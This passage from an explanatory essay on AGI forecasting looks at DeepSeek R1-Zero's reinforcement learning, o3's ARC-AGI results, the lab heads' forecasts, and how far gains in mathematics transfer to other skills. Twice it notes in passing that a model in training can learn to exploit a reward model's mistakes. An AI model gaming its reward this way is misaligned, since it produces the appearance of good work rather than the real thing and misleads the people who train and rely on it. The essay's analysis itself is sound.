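Training strongly reinforces a rare success because it scores well above the model's average on that problem. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every attempt scores the same as the average. This is why the believer in Patel's dialogue expected reinforcement learning to become practical once models were right some of the time.

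The fourth step needs some restraint, because 16 attempts are a small sample and a large change to the weights could damage the model. The algorithm therefore maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. For a good attempt, raising $\rho_i$ increases the total only until it reaches $1+\varepsilon$, so there is no gain from going further in one update. $D_i$ measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and $\beta$, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, makes this a light penalty. An older algorithm called PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's algorithm uses the group average for that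 purpose, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Each update used 32 problems and therefore 512 attempts. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts.

### What the training changed

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. During reinforcement learning, the share of the 2024 problems that the model solved on an average attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of the paper, which forecasters read in January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%.

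R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although no reward depended on length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. These habits were useful, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built the finished model, R1, by first fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, fine-tuned again on a wider range of material, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer. Guo and colleagues tested the model between stages, so the effect of the first round of reinforcement learning is visible separately:

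| Test | Before the first round | After the first round | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 39.6% | 44.6% | 49.2% |
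| IF-Eval, following instructions | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard, general requests | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

The first round helped most in contest mathematics. It barely improved instruction following, and the score for general requests fell slightly. The large gains on those two tests came later, from the wider fine-tuning and the preference rewards. The gain on real software problems was modest. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on them because each attempt takes a long time to check.

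Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that realizing it requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. This supports the broad reading for any task that has such a checker. For a task like writing, the checker would have to be another model, and the model in training can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 training updates.

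The phrase "pure reinforcement learning" also needs qualifying. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the base model's pretraining data already contained many. That data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests in his 2025 essay *The case for AGI by 2030* that this training didn't work before 2024 because earlier models made too many mistakes per step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step solution without error 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. If he is right, better pretraining made the new training possible, and its failures on weaker models gave sceptics little evidence about whether it would keep failing.

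### Inference scaling and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Inference scaling, unlike reinforcement learning, does not change the model's weights. Developers can let the model reason for longer, or have it answer many times and choose among the answers. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

Voting like this works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers, the right answer will almost always win the vote. If it is right 10% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy.

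Reinforcement learning and inference scaling are hard to separate in practice, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to write more. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and the model's answer length and scores both jumped. Some of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore came from extra computation on each question.

Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, as saying that 20 seconds of computation per hand helped a poker program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear result, so in other work extra computation per problem may be a much weaker substitute for model size and training. Todd's essay reports that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the model reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal.

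OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, produced the most discussed result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. A preview of o3 scored between 76% and 88% that December, depending on how much computation it used.

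| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Answers sampled per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, lower compute (December 2024) | 75.7% | 6 | $26 |
| o3 preview, higher compute (December 2024) | 87.5% | 1,024 | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5% | undisclosed | $11.65 |

ARC Prize also published token counts, which work out to about 56,000 tokens per sampled answer in both o3 runs. The second run used about 170 times as much computation because o3 sampled more answers, and this cut the failure rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. The first run had already achieved most of the improvement over GPT-4o, so the extra sampling can't explain most of it. Training on similar puzzles might explain some of the improvement, since OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training set.

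The expensive o3 run cost far more per puzzle than the roughly $5 ARC Prize could pay a person. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about $12 a puzzle, which *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts at roughly 390 times less. That ratio depends on a guess about o3's cost, because OpenAI never sold the preview version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle and then, in spring 2025, about $30,000. The current estimate of $4,560 uses the price of a later model, o3-pro. The other two estimates would make the fall about 260-fold or 2,600-fold. Even the smallest of these drops is very large, so a high early price is a poor reason to think that a capability will stay out of reach in practice.

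ARC Prize became much more optimistic about OpenAI's models with o3, which it called a genuine breakthrough. It also rejected the narrow reading, saying that putting more compute into GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results. ARC Prize did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and expected it to score under 30% on a harder successor test, ARC-AGI-2. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on that test.

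One of ARC Prize's reservations about o3 was soon out of date. ARC Prize believed that the model depended on reasoning that human experts had written and labelled, and so could not learn to reason on its own as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned board games. A month later, R1-Zero learned to reason well without such examples, at least on problems whose answers can be checked.

### What the heads of the laboratories said in January 2025

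Altman came closest to estimating whether current methods suffice. In November 2024 he had said only that the rate of progress was continuing. In January 2025, shortly after the o3 results, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Taken at face value, this means existing methods suffice on the broad reading, though he gave no probability or date. A year earlier he had said AGI would need another breakthrough. He may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that reasoning models were the breakthrough, in which case his two statements are consistent.

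In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis said that AGI could be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five. The change does not show whether he thought existing methods would suffice. In 2026 he still leaned towards the view that AGI would need one or two major innovations beyond scaling, so his shorter forecast may have included time to find them.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in January that he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. 80,000 Hours reports that he calls the goal a "country of geniuses in a data centre", which differs from AGI as Altman or Hassabis would define it. He too gives a date without estimating whether current methods are enough to reach that goal.

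A very short forecast does put a lower limit on the sufficiency estimate, however, because a missing paradigm would take time to find and build. Let $F$ be the forecaster's probability of AGI by some date and $r$ the probability of reaching it by then if current methods fall short. The identity given earlier implies that

$$p \geq \frac{F - r}{1 - r}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within three years, but only a 10% chance ($r$) if it requires a new paradigm. (Both figures are invented, since Amodei published neither.) The forecaster must then think there is at least a 0.6/0.9, or 67%, chance that current methods suffice. If the forecaster thinks automated research could quickly supply the missing paradigm and raises $r$ to 50%, the minimum drops to 40%.

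Forecasters outside the companies also changed their forecasts. 80,000 Hours describes short forecasts spreading through the AI world after o1 and o3. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, was widely read, although its writers expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than in their story. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033, partly because reasoning models had proved costly and had improved less at messy tasks.

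Even people who doubted current methods shortened their forecasts. In a 2025 article cited by 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner observed that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun had once thought human-level AI was decades away, if it came at all, and now thought it was probably about ten years away. Neither had come to believe that language models would be enough.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Todd thought the company heads were probably too optimistic, but that the evidence was strong enough to take them seriously. *The case for AGI by 2030* attributes recent progress to larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning for reasoning, longer thinking, and scaffolding, and argues that all four can continue until at least 2028.

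Developers had been using about four times as much compute for pretraining each year, and better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective. Together, these increased "effective compute" about twelvefold per year. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 250,000, close to Todd's figure of 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028. This would be as large a step as the one from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to GPT-4.

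The newer methods could be scaled up even further. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about $1 million of compute, and the largest companies could spend $1 billion. A developer can also have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them, and that model can then solve harder problems. This partly answers Sutskever's point that there is only one internet, because correct solutions to new problems are data that the internet never contained.

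Todd then extrapolated the time horizon. On a set of software and computer tasks, AI in 2020 could do work that takes a skilled person a few seconds, and by 2024 it could do work that takes almost an hour. If that trend continued, the time horizon would reach several weeks by 2028. Such systems might not count as AGI, but they might speed up AI research enough to produce it.

He expected that around 2030 it would become hard to keep increasing money, chips, electricity and researchers at the same rate. Either AI would be capable enough by then to accelerate its own development, or progress would probably slow down. A forecaster who accepts this argument and sees 2030 pass without AGI should therefore predict a much later date for it. They need not lower their probability that current methods suffice in principle by nearly as much.

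Todd's essay gives no probability that current methods suffice. Most of it shows that developers can keep increasing the inputs, and it relies on benchmark trends to argue that this could lead to general ability. Todd says the main way this could fail is that AI might never handle long, ill-defined tasks that require a lot of context. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks helped least with such tasks. His argument is strongest for coding and mathematics, and it supports a forecast of AGI mainly if skill in those fields is enough to automate AI research.

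### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI later provided one check on this kind of extrapolation with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI first found that the best available score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Time horizons showed a similar pattern and began growing 40% faster in October 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to about 165 two years later.

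The timing only loosely matches the release of reasoning models, because April 2024 was five months before o1-preview came out. The earlier rate is also uncertain, since Epoch AI warns that its figures from before 2023 are unreliable, and few models led the index in those years. GPT-4 alone led it for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). 80,000 Hours thinks a single straight line might fit the whole period, and that if progress did speed up, much of the increase probably came from models thinking for longer.

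The rate of 6 points a year probably understates what pretraining would have achieved by itself, because leading developers had turned their attention to reinforcement learning and were putting less effort into models without reasoning.

Despite these doubts, the index is hard to reconcile with a stall in AI progress when pretraining gains began to fall short of expectations. Someone who had expected a stall in late 2024 should have raised their estimate on the broad reading, though nobody knows what score on the index would correspond to AGI.

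## Whether reinforcement learning and inference scaling were counted as a new paradigm

How much reasoning models should have raised a forecaster's estimate that current methods suffice depends on whether the forecaster already counted reinforcement learning and inference scaling among those methods. People close to the work disagreed about whether to count them. OpenAI staff described the o models as ordinary language models in December 2024, as one of two paradigms in February 2025, and as a repeat of the old scaling path that April. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because each is based on a different feature of the models.

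### The argument that little had changed

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its researcher Nat McAleese said that the o models were still "just" large language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. They added reinforcement learning towards a clear goal, as in AlphaGo, and o3 had more of it than o1. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that extra compute for reinforcement learning improved results much as extra compute for pretraining had, and called this "retracing the scaling path".

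Dario Amodei argued for continuity at greater length in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". As he recalled it, only seven things matter much: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors related to numerical stability. Predicting the next token and reaching a goal are both suitable objectives, so reinforcement learning fits the hypothesis without revision.

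Amodei also compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised badly to other text. GPT-2 did better because its training text came from across the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers extend it from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, it will resemble pretraining in the way that matters most for AGI, but in early 2026 this was still partly a prediction.

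### Amodei's distinction between a better curve and a new paradigm

A year earlier, Amodei had called the same training a "new paradigm". He explained the term in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which separated changes that make scaling cheaper from changes in what developers scale.

He began with an illustrative curve on which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. One formula that fits these figures is

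$$S = 20 + 20\log_{10}(mC)$$

where $S$ is the percentage of tasks solved, $C$ is the cost in millions of dollars and $m$ is what Amodei calls a compute multiplier. Without any improvement in methods, $m$ is 1. An idea that doubles efficiency makes it 2, and the developer can then reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. These shift the curve, but developers are still scaling the same thing.

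He used "shifting the paradigm" to mean changing what is scaled or adding another kind of scaling. From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled pretrained models. In 2024 they began to scale a second stage, reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning. They had spent so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million produced huge gains.

On the illustrative curve, adding $0.9 million to a $100 million pretraining run would raise the score by less than a tenth of a point. Adding the same amount to a second stage that had cost $100,000 would multiply that stage's budget by ten, raising the score by 20 points if its curve had the same slope. The next two tenfold increases would cost another $9 million and then $90 million. Progress from a new kind of scaling can therefore be very fast at first and slow down later without the method having failed.

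Under Amodei's definition, finding another input worth scaling is enough for a new paradigm, even if the developer changes nothing else. Sceptics who say that AGI needs a new paradigm usually mean something that replaces the language model or changes it deeply. Someone can therefore call o1 a new paradigm in Amodei's sense and still consistently think that current methods suffice for AGI.

OpenAI's early statements mostly fit this intermediate position. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". o1's improvement over GPT-4o was concentrated in certain areas. Scores rose from 12% to 74% on AIME, but from 88.0% to 90.8% on MMLU, where there was less room to improve. People did not prefer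 o1-preview's answers on some ordinary writing tasks.

By February 2025, OpenAI was calling reasoning a paradigm. *Introducing GPT-4.5* lists "two complementary paradigms", unsupervised learning (here meaning pretraining) and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 under the first and o1 under the second. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, told Big Technology that reasoning was a new and exciting paradigm but that it depends on pretraining, because a model needs knowledge to reason with and cannot learn reasoning from scratch.

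### How Chollet, LeCun and Marcus classified reasoning models

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thought o3 was fundamentally different from earlier language models. In ARC Prize's analysis, he describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. This works well for familiar tasks but fails when no stored program fits. The model would then have to combine pieces of old programs into a new one, which Chollet believed the GPT models could not do. As evidence, he noted that trying out large numbers of short programs had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years earlier, far more than GPT-4o.

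According to Chollet, o3 searches for a new program while it is answering. Each candidate program is a chain of thought, in effect instructions in ordinary language, and another model presumably evaluates which candidates look promising. He had long recommended program search guided by deep learning as the best path to AGI, but he had meant programs that a computer could run to see whether they worked. Instructions in ordinary language need a model to evaluate them, and its evaluations may be poor on unfamiliar problems.

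He said he was speculating about the mechanism. *o1 A Technical Primer*, a forum post about the earlier model, gives a simpler account in which o1 has no explicit search algorithm. In this account, reinforcement learning taught o1 to do something like searching within a single piece of reasoning, by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and trying another. R1-Zero picked up similar habits from simple rewards, so a separate search is less necessary to explain what o3 could do, though o3 may still have used one. Without a separate search, o3 looks less like a new kind of system and more like a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning.

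Yann LeCun also treats search as the dividing line but gives reasoning models less credit. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says a pure LLM does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and use a separate network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that chain of thought is a "very, very inefficient" way to make a next-token predictor approach reasoning.

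OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems when it gave one answer to each, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. By LeCun's wording, the first result seems to count as that of a pure LLM and the second does not, although both came from the same underlying model.

Gary Marcus looks instead for symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in computer code. He calls systems that combine these with neural networks "neurosymbolic". In his *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), GPT-2 is a pure LLM, GPT-4 probably isn't, and o3 certainly isn't when it writes and runs Python code. His evidence is that models do much better with tools. Apple researchers found that models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight rings when they could not use code, and another group got much better results by letting them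 use it. xAI's Grok 4 also did much better on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

These results support tool use but do not explain the gains from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made its large gain on AIME without running any code. Marcus could reply that a symbolic program had checked its answers during training, but then AlphaGo's training was neurosymbolic for the same reason, since a program decided who had won. (Chollet does in fact call AlphaGo neurosymbolic.)

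The critics of pure scaling also disagree about what should come next. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton thinks adding a symbolic element is probably a mistake. If Marcus's neurosymbolic programme succeeded, that would be evidence against their approaches.

### Four tests applied to o1

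Much of the disagreement arises because people apply different tests of whether two methods are the same. If the test is architecture, o1 continues the earlier approach. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI gave base models further training in reasoning, and DeepSeek did the same with V3. Chollet's remark that o3 proves "architecture is everything" makes sense only if "architecture" covers the whole system, including any search around the network.

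The training signal did change. Pretraining makes a model more likely to write what people wrote, while reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards makes it more likely to write whatever led to a correct answer. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi, AI safety researcher Abram Demski explained why this might matter. A model that only imitates text is limited, at best, to what people can produce in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Automatic checks can raise it again, because a program can confirm an answer that no person has found. Developers had already used reinforcement learning on chatbots since 2022 and on games for longer, so the new parts were the kind of reward and the amount of training.

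Judged by what developers scale, o1 was clearly new. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers from an OpenAI graph that the final o3, which came four months after o1, used ten times as much compute for reasoning training. GPT-5 later improved on GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute in total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the lower compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training.

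Earlier forecasters had named this step in advance, which is the last test of whether it was a new paradigm. In December 2023, Patel listed self-play and fine-tuning on chains of thought among the methods that could add to the effect of a larger model. He called the approach "LLMs++" and wrote that the models would never get near their potential if self-play and synthetic data failed. He therefore already assumed something like o1 in his 70% estimate. Demis Hassabis had hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was working on a similar idea. A lecture from Stanford CS224R (2026) traces the methods back further, to the use of extra computation in poker and Go programs in 2017 and to chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Taking the most common of many answers had also raised the language model Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%.

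| Test | Comparison of o1 with GPT-4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Both are language models that predict the next token | Same |
| Training signal | o1 adds large-scale training on answers that a program can check | Partly new |
| What developers scale | Reinforcement learning and thinking time, as well as pretraining | New |
| Named in advance | Patel and others had described the step by 2023 | Expected |

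The last result is better evidence about the forecasters than about the method. People can describe a breakthrough long before anyone achieves it, and the sceptic in Patel's dialogue had also described this one, saying nobody had demonstrated it. Still, a forecaster who names a breakthrough in advance can't choose afterwards whether it counts.

### Where o1 sits on Alexander's tree

Scott Alexander's family tree of methods in Astral Codex Ten has a separate entry for chain of thought and test-time compute in 2024. This makes o1 a new branch, but a short one, because o1 and GPT-4 share everything up to the chatbots of 2022. Whether o1 counts as a new paradigm on this tree therefore depends on how far a model must be from its predecessors to qualify.

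OpenAI's o1 therefore doesn't support the 2023 claim that AGI needed an advance as large as the transformer, or the view of LeCun, who expects the path to AGI to branch off before the language model. People who said only that the methods of 2023 were missing something can fairly cite o1 as evidence.

A tree is limited here because its branches never join. Reinforcement learning had its own history in poker and Go before developers applied it to language models on a large scale. Hassabis described the aim in 2023 as combining the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. If o1 descends from both, it shares a very recent ancestor with GPT-4 through language models, but through reinforcement learning their common ancestor dates back to the start of modern deep learning. People who stress continuity are following the language model line, while those who see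 a departure give more weight to reinforcement learning.

### How opposite forecasts could both claim success

Two common and seemingly opposite forecasts in 2023 were that scaling alone would not suffice and that no breakthrough was needed. People on both sides cited reasoning models as evidence that they had been right.

| Forecast | If o1 was an ordinary improvement | If o1 was a new paradigm |
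|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone will not suffice | Weakened | Supported |
| No breakthrough is needed | Supported | Weakened |

In a December 2024 passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that scaling had hit a wall in a very narrow sense, since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks. He thought the claim of a wall was false in a larger sense, because developers could now scale the computation a model uses once trained. A month later, according to the web page *o4*, OpenAI's Brad Lightcap similarly said that a shortage of data meant "in some sense, we hit a wall" with pretraining, but that the o series was an entirely new direction in which to scale.

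Two months after Clark wrote, Marcus (2025) declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He and Clark largely agreed about what had happened to pretraining but disagreed about whether "scaling" still meant pretraining.

Even the strict forecast got only limited support from o1, which showed that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve at mathematics and code than a larger pretrained model, but not that larger pretrained models would never have reached the same results. On the other side, John D. Cook's *AGI, ASI, A\*I* counts reasoning models and tool use as major advances since GPT-4, and asks where the field would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed no new methods. That is a good argument for continuing to look for new methods, but it does not settle whether AGI will need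 another one.

Another problem is that the meaning of "current methods" changes over time. A hypothetical forecaster in 2023 might have given a 40% chance that the methods of that year would reach AGI, a 25% chance that they would do so only with the addition of reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, which she considered a new paradigm, and a 35% chance that neither would be enough. If asked about current methods in 2025, she should say 65%, so her published estimate would rise by 25 points even if she had learned nothing from o1. To compare estimates from before and after o1, readers need to know which year's methods each one covers.

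### Whether each side moved the boundary

Each side can accuse the other of deciding after the fact what counted as scaling. Readers can check such a claim by comparing what people wrote before o1's release with what they wrote afterwards.

Marcus had his category before o1 came out. In 2018 he argued for keeping deep learning as one tool among many and combining it with symbols. He repeated the prediction less than seven weeks before o1's release, in Marcus (2024), *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He also says that his 2022 article was aimed at scaling "as it was then defined", meaning pretraining data and compute, which fairly describes the slogan he was attacking.

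He is less convincing about GPT-4, which he doesn't count as a pure LLM because he suspects that its guardrails included symbolic filters. Almost every commercial chatbot has some conventional code around it, so by this standard there would be hardly any pure LLMs to test. His 2024 review had also treated the failings of GPT-4-era systems as evidence against deep learning. If those systems were hybrids, their failings should count against hybrids as well.

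Amodei's description changed from "new paradigm" in January 2025 to "actually just the same" in February 2026. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about what developers scale and the second was about how results respond to scaling. But his 2017 hypothesis, as he now describes it, would fit almost any neural network that improves with more compute, more data and a suitable objective, so o1 could hardly have counted against it.

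Patel's forecast is easier to score because he listed the routes before anyone knew which would work. He later became more doubtful about one of them, reinforcement learning, without redefining it. In December, Patel (2025) argued that if models were close to learning on the job as people do, it would be pointless for developers to train them in advance to use a web browser or Excel.

People stretched the words "scaling" and "pure LLM" to suit their side, but several had made predictions beforehand that can still be judged as originally stated.

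### Demski's lesson about the laboratories

Demski's forecasts had ranged from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had talked to last. The release of o1 persuaded him that leading laboratories were willing to change their recipe when returns diminished, which holds whether or not o1 is classified as a new paradigm. He expected more such changes after the two he counted: training on human feedback, added with ChatGPT in November 2022, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, added in September 2024.

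This is a reason to raise the estimated chance that AGI would arrive by a given date if current methods fall short, but not the estimated chance that current methods suffice.

It is debatable how much o1 shows about switching methods. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) supports Demski's account, reporting that the focus moved to reasoning because pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns. But Chen said in early 2025 that OpenAI had found the new paradigm over the previous year and a half to two years, which puts the start of the work in 2023, well before the public doubts of late 2024. OpenAI also kept scaling pretraining, and GPT-4.5 was its largest model to date. Adding a stage to its recipe before it badly needed one is an encouraging sign of OpenAI's foresight, but it did not require abandoning a method that had stopped working.

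Both of Demski's examples also kept the pretrained language model, so they are weak evidence that a laboratory could quickly replace that model, as LeCun thinks laboratories must. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic and predicts that if scaling stalled, laboratories would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then resume where they had stopped. The history of o1 fits this prediction fairly well because its ingredients were years old, but it is not an example of a laboratory needing an idea that did not yet exist.

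Tsvi objected on those grounds. He argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have so far found few. Success on more and more tasks does not by itself justify expecting success on truly novel ones. Mateusz, another participant, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole, in which fixing each shortcoming only reveals the next. Demski answered that researchers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that the models need only become good enough at AI research to take over the work. Repeated attempts make eventual success more likely but give no reason to expect it soon, so his short forecast depends mostly on the models taking over the research.

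## Limits found in reinforcement learning and longer thinking during 2025

Many forecasters shortened their timelines at the start of 2025 because of reasoning models, but by the autumn many had lengthened them again. Skill at mathematics and code was carrying over to other work less than people had hoped, further reinforcement learning looked very expensive, and some evidence suggested that it added no new ability. Researchers have since answered much of the concern about cost and ability, but the concern about limited transfer has held up better.

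### Transfer from checkable tasks to other work

Developers had good reason to expect that training models on some tasks would improve them at others, because fine-tuning models to follow instructions had made them helpful with almost every kind of request. According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry hoped that the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would spread in the same way. Instead, the models got much better at those subjects but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company said that this lengthened his forecast, because he had seen such transfer as one plausible route to very rapid progress and now thought it was basically ruled out.

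Experimental results are more mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, and another was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

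| Average of four tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, health care) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning clearly transferred better than imitation, which damaged the model's ordinary skills. But most of its gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Scores on the other three tests rose by about 9.5 points on average. Imitation raised the planning score just as much, so part of that gain may have come from the model learning the answer format the test required. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

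Later work suggests that the result depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming but not in all areas. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed other skills less than imitation did but improved them only a little.

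None of these tests is much like organising an event. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested something a little closer, open-ended conversation, where answers can't be checked automatically. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and another on chat requests with answers scored by a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

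| Test | Before training | Mathematics, automatic check | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition problems | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval, programming | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, conversation | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard, conversation | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

On two conversation tests, training on mathematics produced 45% and 71% of the gain from chat training. The model trained on chat did about as well at mathematics and code as the one trained on mathematics. More checkable data didn't seem to help much, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. However, an AI model judged the conversations, and the untrained model had never learned to hold one, so some of these gains were probably easy to achieve.

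The obvious remedy is to train directly on open-ended work, but a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried to prevent this by comparing attempts in pairs against a list of criteria and changing the criteria as training went on. In 70.5% of comparisons, people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's. The method relies on the premise, argued by the believer in Patel's 2023 dialogue, that judging work is easier than producing it.

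On the broad reading, poor transfer is mainly a reason to expect AGI later, because developers must train on each kind of work separately. It should also make people less confident that current methods suffice if they think there is no practical way to judge much valuable work. Creative writing is fairly easy to judge, but it may take years to find out whether a company chose the right strategy.

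### How little a long attempt teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the usual argument about training efficiency in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It starts with how much information each kind of training provides, measured in *bits*. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

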